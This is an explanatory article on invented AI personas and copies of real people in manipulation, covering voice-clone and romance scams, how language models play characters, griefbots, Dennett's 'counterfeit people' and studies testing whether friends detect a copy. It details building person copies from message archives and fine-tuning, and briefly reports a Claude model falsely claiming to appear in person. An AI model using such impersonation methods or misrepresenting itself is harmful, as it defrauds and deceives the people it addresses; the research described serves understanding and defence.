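# Invented characters and copies of real people in AI manipulation

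## What invented personas and copies are

A computer program that writes or talks like a person can imitate a real person or play an invented one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do both in text, and related programs generate voices and pictures. Companies sell artificial characters as friends and partners. Criminals use both these characters and imitations of real people to get money. Some people also worry that an AI system pursuing an aim of its own could influence people in the same way.

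In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and he played what Del Mastro believed was her daughter screaming and pleading for help. According to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, the callers kept her on the phone for roughly five hours, warned her not to speak to anyone else, and got her to wire about $5,400 from several locations. SFist describes the voice as an AI clone. Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) describes the use of AI only as suspected, which seems right, since a frightened parent can't easily judge what produced a scream. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) records a similar case from 2025.

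The other case, from *AI Scams Reach New Threat Levels*, a cover story by AARP, the American organisation for older people, developed more slowly. A widow thought she had found love again online. Her new partner sent pictures and videos of herself and talked about spending the rest of their lives together, but said she first had to finish a job on an oil rig and could not afford to fly out for a visit. The widow kept sending money until her bank warned her that she was being defrauded. The U.S. Secret Service's *Stay Safe Online* describes how criminals search a person's public posts for details of their life and personality, then build a relationship with them over a long period.

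Del Mastro paid because she thought she knew the voice. If a machine made that voice, it was a *copy*, an imitation of one particular real person, living or dead, in text, voice or image. A copy exploits *borrowed trust*, the trust its *target* (the person it addresses) already has in the original. The woman on the oil rig was an *invented persona*, a character with no real original whom somebody has given a name, a history and a manner. The widow had no earlier reason to trust her. The persona instead filled an *emotional role*, in this case partner. Other emotional roles include confidant, parent and mentor.

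Many personas are part invention and part copy. For more than eight years, romance scammers have stolen photographs of Hunter Bigham, a furniture sales executive in Tupelo, Mississippi, and attached made-up lives to them. Frontline's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, lists a widowed petroleum geologist in Houston, a Spanish secret agent and, often, a worker stuck on an oil rig. Reporters found 177 Facebook accounts with his picture under the name Henry Clerk (or Clark). These profiles work as inventions because the targets had never heard of Bigham and so had no prior reason to trust his face. They still share one weakness with copies, which is that people can find the real person. Bigham says that up to 15 victims a day contacted him at the peak.

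Another mixture is an invented person who borrows an institution's standing. *Coon Rapids Man Pleads Guilty to $1.29M Romance Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Minnesota, describes scammers posing as "a real or plausible but fictitious person", such as a senior diplomat or military official. People recognize the role of diplomat even when the person is made up.

Personas and copies also differ in whether the target knows they are artificial. A *disclosed persona* is one that the user knows to be a machine, like the characters in a *companion app*, a product that offers artificial friendship, romance or emotional support. An *undisclosed persona* passes as human. Copies can also be disclosed. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat program, of the kind now called a *griefbot*, that would let grandchildren ask a dead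 grandparent for advice. In practice, disclosure can be unclear. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it would deliver "in person" and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

### Invented identities before language models

Invented personas don't require computers. In 1965 Donald Lowry founded a mail-order lonely hearts club in Illinois that became the Church of Love. Its mailings told of Mother Maria and her "Angels of Love", young women who lived on a farm and were preparing a paradise called Chonda-Za, which members would one day share. *U.S. v. Lowry* (1992), the Seventh Circuit appeals court opinion that upheld his fraud conviction, describes how the scheme worked. Lowry or his employees wrote all the letters from a few rooms in Moline. Each Angel had her own background, personality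 and writing style, and Lowry used different stationery for different Angels. Mother Maria's letters were in broken English.

The men wrote back, and one testified to sending more than 1,500 letters to his favourite Angels. Others left the church everything in their wills, and several planned to marry an Angel called Vanessa. The business took in $4.5 million between 1982 and 1985. According to the podcast FBI Retired Case File Review (2018), the retired agent who ran the investigation puts the number of victims at 31,000. That is an average of about $145 a man, so most must have paid rather little.

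Joan Sue Greene was a persona invented by a male psychiatrist in his early fifties, and money played no part in the deception. *The Strange Case of the Electronic Lover* (Van Gelder, 1985) calls him Alex. From about 1983, he presented Joan in CompuServe's chat channels as a New York neuropsychologist in her twenties whom a drunken driver had left mute, disfigured and in a wheelchair. She was funny and generous, and dozens of women confided in her before learning in early 1985 who she really was. The supposed disability explained why Joan would not talk on the phone or meet anyone. Alex gave her a mail drop, a special telephone line and an elaborate biography, though he sometimes told different versions to different people. Her friends even got postcards from Cyprus when she was supposedly on her honeymoon there.

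Some disabled women were the first to notice that her condition sounded far-fetched. Her closer friends wouldn't listen until months later. "I feel as if she died," one of them told Van Gelder.

By 2012, when US postal inspectors began investigating a Nigerian scammer named Sunmola, people looking for partners had moved to dating websites. The US Department of Justice describes dozens of fictitious profiles with photographs from the hacked accounts of real American men. Sunmola posed as a soldier stationed overseas or an engineer on a contract in South Africa, and courted dozens of women. Like Lowry, he had help. Someone had to write every message, remember what each woman had been told, and make each character sound different.

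### Manipulation, fraud and dependence

Through his letters, Lowry took money by deceit, exploited loneliness, and led some men to organise their lives around people who did not exist. Each of these harms can happen without the others.

Fraud is the most precisely defined of these terms because its definition is set by statute. Under US federal law, mail fraud is using the mails to carry out a "scheme or artifice to defraud", and wire fraud is using wire communications to do so. Both require proof of intent to defraud. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set this out in a case where prosecutors had charged two people with contracting to graze cattle for twelve producers, for more than $300,000, then honouring one contract and failing to refund payments. The charge did not depend on a false identity or courtship.

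Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that gets round a person's judgement by playing on a fear, a need or an affection, rather than giving reasons, as honest persuasion does. Philosophers disagree about its limits, including whether a plain lie about grazing counts. Joan manipulated people without defrauding them of anything. She gave more than she took, and sent a bedridden friend a laptop and two dozen roses. But another friend, Janis Goodall, recalled that if you questioned Joan, she would turn the conversation into an argument about whether you really loved her. Manipulation also doesn't need a long attachment, since an undisclosed persona could frighten somebody out of voting in one conversation.

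Dependence means relying on a persona in a way that the user finds hard to cut back, or that pushes out other relationships and activities. It can develop without any deception. Van Gelder observed in 1985 that some people became addicted to computer relationships themselves, and most of them were presumably typing to people who were honest about who they were. A user of a companion app can also become dependent while knowing exactly what the character is.

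Attachment can also outlast the deception that produced it. Fortune (2026) reported on Jean, an American romance scam victim who, according to the headline, knew about the deception and still paid. The legal definition depends on the scammer's intent, which doesn't change when the victim discovers the deception. But a warning that the lover is fake won't help someone much if they already know.

### How a language model plays a character

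A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process produces characters because people wrote most of the training text, and predicting what comes next depends on who is speaking. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, unaware that David wants the job himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what both of them know and want.

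In this literature, *persona* has a broader meaning than a fake identity. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Marks and colleagues argue that the first phase of training teaches a model to simulate many such speakers, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. In any case, the Assistant is a default that instructions can override. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) scores how strongly a model's replies express a given persona, on average, and notes that the score may be low under the ordinary Assistant instructions but high when a written instruction asks for that persona.

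The simplest tool is a written instruction. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes text, invisible to the user, that comes before the conversation, outlines the character and may include sample dialogue. The model then produces what a person fitting that outline would plausibly say. The outline can be short because the model can draw the rest from novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text.

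Each exchange is added to the text that the model continues, so the conversation can extend or overwrite the original sketch of the persona. Shanahan and colleagues compare this with a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, while a model only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, an invented persona's sister has no name until the target asks for it. Once the model has given a name, it is in the text and later replies can stay consistent with it.

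*Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that characters tend to become inconsistent in long conversations and that instructions about style are not enough to prevent this. Developers therefore add stored memories. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built a memory with three levels: summaries of individual conversations, groups of related events, and broad patterns such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". A second program selects the memories relevant to the current exchange and gives them to the model.

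The last, optional tool changes the model itself. Shi and colleagues trained a small open model further on real message histories. Each example paired a conversation up to some point with the reply the person actually sent. Their smallest training set had 500 examples, and they put the computing cost at less than $5.

### What a copy needs

All of these tools work for both invented personas and copies, but a copy also needs material about the person it imitates. Wellyanto and colleagues built a copy of their lead author. He gathered 434,085 messages from six platforms, dated 2013 to 2024 and involving 2,949 other people. He also took a 120-question personality test, supplied a profile of his writing habits, and spent an hour on a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat. The text sent to the model was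 then about 31,000 tokens long, including about 25,000 tokens of old messages and 1,500 of instructions.

An invented persona also needs a personality and a past, but its author can make them up, and no detail is wrong as long as it is consistent with the rest. A copy has to match a real person, so a question about their sister's name has a right answer. The copy also must not know things that the person doesn't. Shi and colleagues say the task includes avoiding expertise that the original lacks and matching a style that changes with the topic and the person being addressed.

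A copy probably needs less data than that archive held, given what Shi and colleagues tried with 500 examples. Getting access to someone's messages is harder. The lead author could download his own because privacy rules oblige platforms to give users their messages. An outsider has no such right and would have to steal them or use what is public. Imitating someone in a short phone call takes much less data, since screaming and pleading reveal little about a person's vocabulary or opinions. But the real person may be at work with her phone switched on, so the target could call her to check. The callers who targeted Del Mastro dealt with that by keeping Del Mastro on the line and telling her not to talk to anyone else.

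## The argument that inventing is easier, and its limits

The argument that inventing someone is often easier than copying someone starts from the fact that a real person can be contacted. The callers had to keep Del Mastro on the line because she could otherwise have phoned her daughter. Lowry didn't have that problem with Vanessa, the Angel several men planned to marry, because nobody could call a real Vanessa. Supporters of the argument can add that building a copy takes private data, and that an invented character can be adapted to whoever it talks to and used with thousands of people.

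### The case for inventing

People who know the original can test a copy against their own memories. Wellyanto and colleagues had to limit this in their Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge chats with two hidden partners, a friend and an impersonator, and tries to pick out the friend. They gave each round a fixed topic, partly to stop judges from asking questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would "trivialize the game". Players who asked personal questions off the topic stood to lose that round's prize. Outside a laboratory, people are free to ask such questions. The same paper cites another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations of a volunteer failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, to whom a copy is much like an invented character.

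An invented persona mostly has to be consistent with itself. *Cognibit* (2026), a paper on AI "twins" that socialise on their users' behalf, warns that a fabricated but consistent personality could make romance scams more believable than today's static fake profiles, because the twin can hold a coherent conversation on its own. This is a prediction, and keeping a persona consistent takes some work. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that a model that adopts any persona on demand can be too changeable for a stable relationship, so a developer who wants such a relationship has to engineer a stable character.

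Targets may explain away some of an invented character's contradictions. A commenter on *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, an online post, wrote that they could still love someone who was confused about their own past, and warned against underestimating how much people will rationalise when they want to. Joan's friends did something similar with her disability. Contradictions in a copy of a real person are harder to excuse because the target can compare the copy with that person.

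A more straightforward difference is that copying a real person requires private data and inventing a character doesn't, though this matters much less for famous people, who publish hours of their speech and opinions. VentureBeat's *Snoop Dogg, sentient AI and the Arrival Mind Paradox* describes both celebrity faces and a friendly "new fictional persona" as ways to get people to lower their guard. Copying a well-known rapper may be hardly more difficult than inventing a character.

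Copying a real person also carries the risk that the person will come forward and deny everything. For years, Hunter Bigham heard from women who had traced the scammers' photographs to him. A dead person can't deny a copy, although the relatives can. An invented character has the opposite weakness, because it can never appear in person. A reader commenting on *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023), a philosopher's blog post, imagines arranging a date with an artificial person, who doesn't show up, "And that will be that." Another reader replied that meeting in person was no longer always necessary, since school boards had moved their meetings to Zoom during the pandemic. Romance scammers have also had a long time to develop excuses for not meeting. Work on an oil rig can explain months of absence, and Joan's wheelchair and injuries did so for about two years.

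An invented character also doesn't have to resemble a real person, so its author is free to make it attractive. A convincing copy of someone's sister has to include her irritating traits. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of people in romantic relationships with AI, 19 participants said they had considered their own emotional needs when designing a partner. One of them, who described being withdrawn, had a partner that encouraged going out and meeting people. These users knowingly chose their partners' traits, but *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes how someone else could make those choices. Its hypothetical avatars change their gender, hair colour, accent and mannerisms to suit one person, using that person's past conversations and live reactions. The paper also cites research in which adding a small fraction of a person's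 own features to an artificial face made that person trust it more.

*Janet must die*, a forum post, presents an extreme version of this idea. It describes an artificial being that knows everything about you and can always find an argument you will accept, so that you would fight to keep it and losing it would hurt more than losing a child. Someone replying in the same thread says they have never felt the presence of another mind when talking to a bot and would shut Janet off without hesitation. Neither post is evidence of how most people would behave. The freedom to tailor an invented character is an advantage only if tailoring adds influence, which experiments would have to test.

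The strongest part of the case is probably that an invented character can be reused on many people. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* uses the term *relational scarcity* for the limits that finite time, attention and feeling place on the number and depth of a person's relationships. Lowry got round these limits by hiring letter writers. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once for the price of the computing. It could also run thousands of copies of Del Mastro's daughter, but very few people would wire money for her, whereas an invented widower can write to anyone.

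### What a copy has from the start

Copying someone the target already loves avoids most of the relationship-building that an invented character requires. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026), a paper on AI agents that help users manipulate other people, summarises research on romance scams as exploitation in stages, including intimacy-building and emotional grooming. Those stages take weeks, and the target can lose interest at any point. Del Mastro already loved her daughter, and she probably wouldn't have spent five hours on the phone, wiring money from one place after another, for a stranger.

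Part of the reason may be what psychologists call the caregiving system. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) distinguishes it from attachment, which leads people to seek comfort when they are distressed. Caregiving leads them to protect someone else who seems to be in distress. De Freitas writes about companion apps, some of whose characters plead with the user not to leave, but a child's scream is surely a stronger trigger of the same kind. An invented persona can plead too, but De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on users who are already more attached. If so, an invented persona has to build the attachment before it can exploit it.

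Urgency also makes the memory test much less useful. The target has to think of a question, ask it, and judge the answer, and a caller who says that someone will die within the hour leaves little time for that. A sobbing caller has an excuse for not remembering a birthday present. If the copy only has to last through one frightening conversation, the target may never ask the questions that would expose it.

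There are also some roles an invented character can't fill. A stranger who offers to become a widow's partner couldn't introduce himself as her son. Employees often follow an instruction because it came from their boss, and they have no such relationship with an invented character. A copy of the real son or boss can exploit both the affection and the obligation people already feel toward that person.

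### A worked example

The numbers in this example are chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose a target makes n checks, where a check is anything that could expose the deception, such as a question about the past, an odd turn of phrase or a request for a video call. Let q be the chance of surviving one check. Let t be the chance that the target, having accepted the copy or persona, does what it asks. Then

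success = qⁿ × t

In a hypothetical case, the copy has a q of 0.95 and a t of 0.5, since the target already trusts the original. The invented character has a higher q, 0.99, because it has fewer facts to get wrong. Its t is only 0.02 after 2 checks, when the target barely knows it, but rises to 0.3 after 20.

| | Chance of surviving all checks | t | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 2 checks | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
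| Invention, 2 checks | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Copy, 20 checks | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Invention, 20 checks | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

After 2 checks, the copy is more than twenty times as likely to succeed as the invented character, but after 20 the invented character is more likely to succeed. The copy had all its trust at the beginning, so each further check can only lower its chance of success. The checks lower the invented character's chance only slightly, while its t rises fifteenfold.

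With these numbers, the reversal depends on both the higher q and the growing trust. If the invention's t stayed at 0.02, it would take 79 checks to overtake the copy, and by then each would succeed less than 1% of the time. If the invention had the copy's q of 0.95, its success after 20 checks would be only 0.11, still below the copy's. The result is also fragile, because raising the copy's q from 0.95 to 0.97 brings its success after 20 checks to 0.27 and puts it back in front.

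Comparing the two after the same number of checks also slightly understates how well a copy works, because a scammer using one doesn't have to wait for the twentieth check. He can ask for the money after the second and have a 0.45 chance of getting it. A scammer using an invented character does better to wait, and then has a 0.25 chance. If each asks at the better moment, the copy is more likely to succeed against any single target. The invented character has the advantage when the aim takes a long time to achieve, such as getting a series of payments or slowly changing someone's opinions.

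An invented character also has the advantage when there are many targets. If it keeps 1,000 people talking through 20 checks, with a success rate of about 0.25 per person, it would succeed with about 245 of them. A copy of someone with ten close relatives would succeed with only four or five, even at the point where it does best. The number might be lower still, because relatives talk to each other and the one who reaches the real person will warn the rest.

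Raising q to the power n assumes that the checks are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next, which is doubtful. Suppose that 5% of targets immediately ask something the copy can't answer, and the other 95% never do. The chance of surviving one check is still 0.95, but the chance of surviving 20 is also 0.95, instead of 0.36. The copy's overall chance of success is then about 0.48, nearly twice the invention's. Real targets fall somewhere between these two cases. Joan's closer friends had decided that she was real and kept believing it despite a good deal of contrary evidence. But someone who has noticed one strange answer may start asking harder questions, and then q falls as the conversation goes on.

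Some checks are also stronger than others. Twenty messages about the weather probably test a copy of the target's daughter less than one call to the daughter's own number. An invented character that can answer any question about its childhood may still fail when the target offers to pay for a flight so they can meet.

A different problem with the growth in t is that the formula leaves out people who don't keep talking. Most people who get a message from an unknown admirer presumably never answer, and many who do will drift away. They haven't caught anybody out, so they don't count as failed checks. The people still talking at the twentieth check are the ones who liked the persona, so some of the apparent growth in trust comes from the others having left. The 245 successes are therefore out of 1,000 people who stay, and a scammer might have to write to many more to find them.

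### Whether someone new can fill a role

A target can come to trust an invented character only if they accept someone new as a partner or confidant. People can do this, as when widows remarry, but psychologists disagree about how far one figure can replace another and whether a figure who doesn't exist can do so.

The developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth, a founder of attachment research, supplies evidence for both sides. Her paper *Attachments Beyond Infancy* defines an affectional bond as a fairly lasting tie to a partner who matters "as a unique individual and is interchangeable with none other". An attachment is an affectional bond in which a person also seeks security and comfort from the partner. So no one can wholly replace an attachment figure. But Ainsworth also says that children who lack security with their parents may find it with an older sibling, a grandparent, a teacher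 or a coach, and that mentors, priests and therapists can act as parental figures for adults. A therapist may be very important for a few years, until the meetings stop. Somebody new can therefore provide comfort without replacing the old bond, and that may be enough for a manipulator.

People who turn to AI companions often lack this comfort elsewhere. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites users who downloaded companion chatbots because an injury or living alone had left them lonely. It also cites research in which distressed people with little human company became attached to a chatbot when they felt its replies gave them support and security. This kind of emotional need isn't tied to a particular person.

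Research on favourite television programmes supports a weaker version of the same idea. *Social surrogacy* (2009) reports four studies of whether one-sided relationships in favourite programmes can give people a sense of belonging. Participants said they turned to these programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching. In another of the studies, thinking about a favourite programme protected people's mood and self-esteem after a threat to a close relationship, but thinking about a programme they didn't especially like did not. This is slight evidence against the idea that any pleasant character will do, because the benefit came only from a programme viewers already cared about.

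Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024), in *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, asked people to rate how well a favourite YouTube creator and people they knew met emotional needs, such as cheering them up when sad. On average, the creator came below someone close to them and above an acquaintance. A second study, with 501 people in the US and UK, found the same order, including among the 155 who rated a different sort of figure, such as a celebrity or fictional character. These ratings are people's opinions of what helps them, which may be wrong. An invented persona that has talked with its target for months may well rank higher, because a chatbot can reply and the figures in these studies couldn't.

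Predicting which character will appeal to whom is harder. According to a common theory, anxiously attached people, who worry a lot about rejection, treat favourite media figures as safe substitutes for unreliable friends and partners. MacNeill and DiTommaso (2021), in *An Attachment Perspective on Favorite Media Figures*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom named a fictional character. They expected the more anxious participants to choose warm, steady and sensitive figures. Instead, those participants tended to prefer characters who were apprehensive and tense (correlations of 0.33 and 0.27), with poorer reasoning. MacNeill and DiTommaso suggest that people may like characters who resemble them. They measured each trait with a single question, and people may not want the same traits in a partner as in a favourite sitcom character. Still, someone inventing a confidant for an anxious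 target would probably have started with a warm, steady character, which is not the kind that anxious participants in this study tended to prefer.

An invented character can also become irreplaceable once a user has bonded with it. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic roleplay, many users wrote that they had lost their companion altogether. De Freitas reports that Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. An invented character starts by filling a role, but after some months the user may no longer want anyone else in that role. This looks a lot like Ainsworth's definition of a bond, except that the partner is invented.

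### Griefbots and irreplaceable people

Many philosophers and mourners would say that this research leaves out what love is about. A widower grieves for one particular woman, not for the lack of a wife, and even a happy second marriage doesn't bring her back. If that is right, a griefbot can't bring her back either, however closely it copies her manner.

Campbell, Liu and Nyholm set out this argument in detail in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* They first give up an easy version of it, that a relationship with a program is too unlike a marriage to be the same relationship, because a single relationship can survive enormous change. Zelle and Yani, a couple they invent, go from friends to lovers to spouses to bitter enemies, and it would be odd to say that they had four relationships.

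Campbell and colleagues argue that a relationship can't survive one person being swapped for another. In the film *Swan Song*, a dying man called Cameron secretly gives his place in the family to a clone who has all his memories. His wife, Poppy, doesn't notice. Campbell and colleagues alter the story so that doctors later cure Cameron and he lives on elsewhere, which makes it hard to claim that the clone has become him. They think Poppy is now in a new relationship with someone she has only just met. To support this, they imagine a mother, Tara, who believes that one of her newborn twins has died. After she has spent a week bonding with Sia, someone secretly exchanges Sia for the other twin, Dia. Tara's relationship with Sia hasn't continued through Dia, however alike the two girls are. Campbell and colleagues conclude that a relationship with a griefbot could continue a relationship with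 a dead person only if the griefbot were that person.

Campbell and colleagues then argue that the copy isn't the person. Companies often build a copy while the person is still alive, and one person can't be two. Saying that the copy becomes the person at the moment of death looks like a rule made up to save the conclusion, because nothing inside the program need change at that moment. The program has no physical continuity with a human body. Campbell and colleagues also deny that it has psychological continuity, because they think a language model's fluent text is poor evidence that it has any beliefs or memories. This last claim is the most open to dispute, but their argument doesn't need it, at least for copies that companies make during a person's life.

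The swap cases rest on intuition. Someone could accept that Poppy has a different husband and still ask what she has lost, since her days are the same as before. Campbell and colleagues take this question seriously, and go on to ask whether a relationship with a griefbot could be as good for someone as a close relationship with a human.

Campbell and colleagues think a relationship with a griefbot can't be valuable in itself. Close relationships are valuable partly because both people understand, respect, trust and care about each other, and have chosen to stay. A griefbot, which probably isn't conscious, does none of this. It also has no life of its own to share. If someone asks what it has been doing, it may falsely say it has been baking blueberry muffins. Campbell and colleagues compare it to Jay, an imaginary man who behaves like a perfect friend to a woman called May but has no inner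 experience. He never chose the friendship and can't end it. Most people would agree that May has less than she would with a real friend.

Plenty of human relationships are bad, and someone in one of them might be better off with a griefbot. Talking to a griefbot might also help a mourner keep up a bond with the dead person, much as visiting a grave does, even though the griefbot isn't that person. The paper expects the practical effects on grief, health and loneliness to vary widely and says that only research can settle them. Some harms can be specific to copies of real people. A user of Project December, one of the early services, was distressed when a copy of her dead lover told her he was "in hell". The same words from an invented stranger would probably have upset her less.

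This helps the argument for inventing somewhat when copies are disclosed. A mourner who knows her husband is dead may be reminded of it by every imperfect reply, while an invented companion has no original to fall short of. But the argument about value applies just as much to inventions, since Jay isn't a copy of anyone. It also doesn't protect a target who has been fooled, because even an irreplaceable person can be easy to imitate briefly. Poppy goes on loving the man in her house because she thinks he is Cameron, and Del Mastro paid for a similar reason.

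### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted laws against both making such imitations and passing them on. In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he compared them to forged money. Societies have punished forgers harshly because forgery undermines trust, and AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who pass for real online. Dennett called these "the most dangerous artifacts in human history." He proposed a digital watermark, like the pattern that protects many banknotes, with severe penalties for removing it. Phones and computers would be set to warn the user.

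This covers invented people as well as copies. A counterfeit person only has to pass as a person, just as a forged banknote only has to pass as money and doesn't have to imitate a particular note. Lowry's Vanessa would therefore qualify as fully as a copy of a real woman. Dennett's explanation of the danger also applies to both. People readily take the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He thought even experts could hardly avoid doing this with anything that talks sensibly. Those who control the counterfeits could then use people's fears to manipulate them, and people who could no longer tell what was real might give up and become passive. Dennett thought democracy could not survive that.

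In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher reduces Dennett's case to two premises, that the law should forbid and severely punish whatever risks destroying democracy or freedom, and that counterfeit people do risk this. Danaher finds the argument weak and thinks people may have more ways of coping than Dennett allows. Artificial people could also strengthen someone's abilities, for example as private tutors, and Dennett has to assume that the harmful uses will far outweigh the helpful ones.

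Danaher's main criticism concerns motive. It builds on a comment by a reader, Tim Worstall, who described two ways to counterfeit a coin. A forger could use cheap metal, which made people doubt their money, or strike good metal without the ruler's permission, which mostly reduced the ruler's income and power. Danaher suspects that some of the alarm about counterfeit people resembles the ruler's complaint. Several early studies found that generative AI raised the output of less skilled workers the most, which would erode the advantage of highly educated people, including philosophers. Danaher admits to being one of those people and says that the findings may not last. This is a plausible enough explanation of why professors worry, but it does little to show that Dennett was wrong, because a person with a selfish reason to fear fraud can still be right about it.

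Other critics accused Dennett of contradicting himself. They asked why a chatbot would be counterfeit if having beliefs only means that it is useful to treat a system as having them. Commenters at Daily Nous answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, which takes more, such as consciousness. Danaher agrees, and adds that powerful people could misuse an army of artificial persons even if each were as real as anyone else. One commenter also said that the intentional stance was only a little useful for ChatGPT and soon broke down. That judgement from 2023 probably no longer holds, but the distinction between beliefs and personhood doesn't depend on it.

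Schliesser worries more about the response to impostors than about the impostors themselves. People already use passwords, identity cards and passport controls against impostors, and they still marry and vote in person, so civilisation isn't entirely online. Fear of being fooled could lead governments to build a surveillance society to prove who is human. That is a fair objection to a total ban, although the existing checks leave gaps that someone inventing a character can exploit. A bank asks for identification before it opens an account, but few people ask for it when someone starts being kind to them.

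In closing caveats, Danaher accepts that artificial people could still manipulate and exploit, but argues that their likeness to people isn't the main source of this danger, since many other forms of AI could do the same. That may be true of political propaganda, but it seems wrong for romance fraud, where the widow kept sending money because she thought a woman on an oil rig wanted to spend the rest of her life with her. A watermark that reliably exposed that woman as software might have protected the widow's savings. It wouldn't help the users of a companion app, who have known from the first day that they are talking to software.

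## Experiments on copying a particular person

The case for inventing characters depends on the assumption that people will usually detect a copy of someone they know. Several research groups have checked this with *acquaintance tests*, in which people judge whether they are talking to someone they know or to a copy of that person.

### Judges who know the original

In the Personal Imitation Game, from November 2026, a judge has at most ten minutes in a shared chat room to tell a friend from an impersonator. Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game with only human players, in ten groups of three people who knew each other. The players discussed how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train, or defuse a bomb in a museum. If the judge guessed right, the judge and the real friend got $5 each. Otherwise, the impersonator got $10.

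Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing. So ten minutes of chat about an elephant reveals little of who a person is, even to someone who knows them well. Closeness may also help both the judge, who knows what to look for, and the imitator, who knows what to imitate. In the closest group the judges were wrong every time, while in two other close groups they were right every time.

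The team then tested its copy of the lead author, which was built from ten years of his messages and ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. The judges came from a group of twenty men who had known him for two to thirteen years, and nobody told them a machine would be playing. In the first test, the copy took the author's place and played against one of his friends, who was also imitating him. Judges chose the copy in 7 of 10 rounds. In the last test, the copy played against the author himself, and judges chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

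Neither result can be distinguished from chance. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 in about 34% of sets of ten tosses, and at least as uneven as 13 to 7 in about 26% of sets of twenty. To rule out chance at the usual standard, judges would have had to agree in 9 of the 10 rounds or 15 of the 20. The second result is consistent with a copy that friends can't tell from the author, but also with one that they would identify four times in five.

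The design of the last round makes its results even harder to interpret. The author was answering two judges at once, while each judge had a separate instance of the copy, so he may have been less like himself than usual. The judges had also read the copy's messages in the first round, so they may have been comparing the copy partly with itself. The rule against personal questions is a bigger limitation, because those questions were the judges' best way to tell the author from the copy.

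When asked afterwards, 14 of the 20 friends said they had not suspected an AI. Friends who noticed something wrong often thought the imitation was overdone. The copy used too many emojis and repeated "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It also wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, although the author tends to save it for the end. One judge called his partner incompetent and got no reaction, although the real author "would've pushed back". The model's instructions to stay on topic may explain some of this.

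IMPersona, from April 2025, is an earlier study that tested older models in far more conversations. Shi and colleagues recruited 114 participants to chat with copies of 12 people they knew, or with the people themselves. Each chat had only one partner and lasted three minutes. The *pass rate* is the share of conversations in which the judge took the partner for the real human. Judges also rated how human the partner seemed, from 1 to 7. Some chats started from a general topic, such as pineapple on pizza, and others from a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

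| Partner | Pass rate | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 5.41% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, instructions only | 12.50% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | 25.00% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, trained on 500 examples | 25.43% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, trained on 4,000 examples | 35.14% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, all examples, no memory | 42.11% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
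| Llama, all examples, with memory | 44.44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.53% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

All the copies except the one marked "no memory" had the three-level memory. The real people were mistaken for machines almost 30% of the time, because people looking out for machines will sometimes take a friend for one. The best copy's 44% should therefore be compared with the real people's 71% rather than with 100%. The "instructions only" models had a sample of the person's chats to imitate but no further training. Llama, a small open model, matched the best of these after training on 500 examples.

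The memory system helped less than one might expect. It raised the rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17, but the rating on general topics fell from 3.48 to 3.19. Copies sometimes forced a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong. The pass rate rose by about two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

The models given only instructions tended to be too polished and too enthusiastic. The trained ones sounded better but changed the subject abruptly. Shi and colleagues suspect the abrupt changes come from the training messages, since friends often text about something that has just happened outside the chat.

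How often judges texted the real person predicted whether they could detect the copy better than how close the two were. Even siblings and good friends struggled if they rarely texted. A mother who mostly phones her daughter may therefore be bad at spotting texts that imitate her. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, who are probably harder to fool than the average parent.

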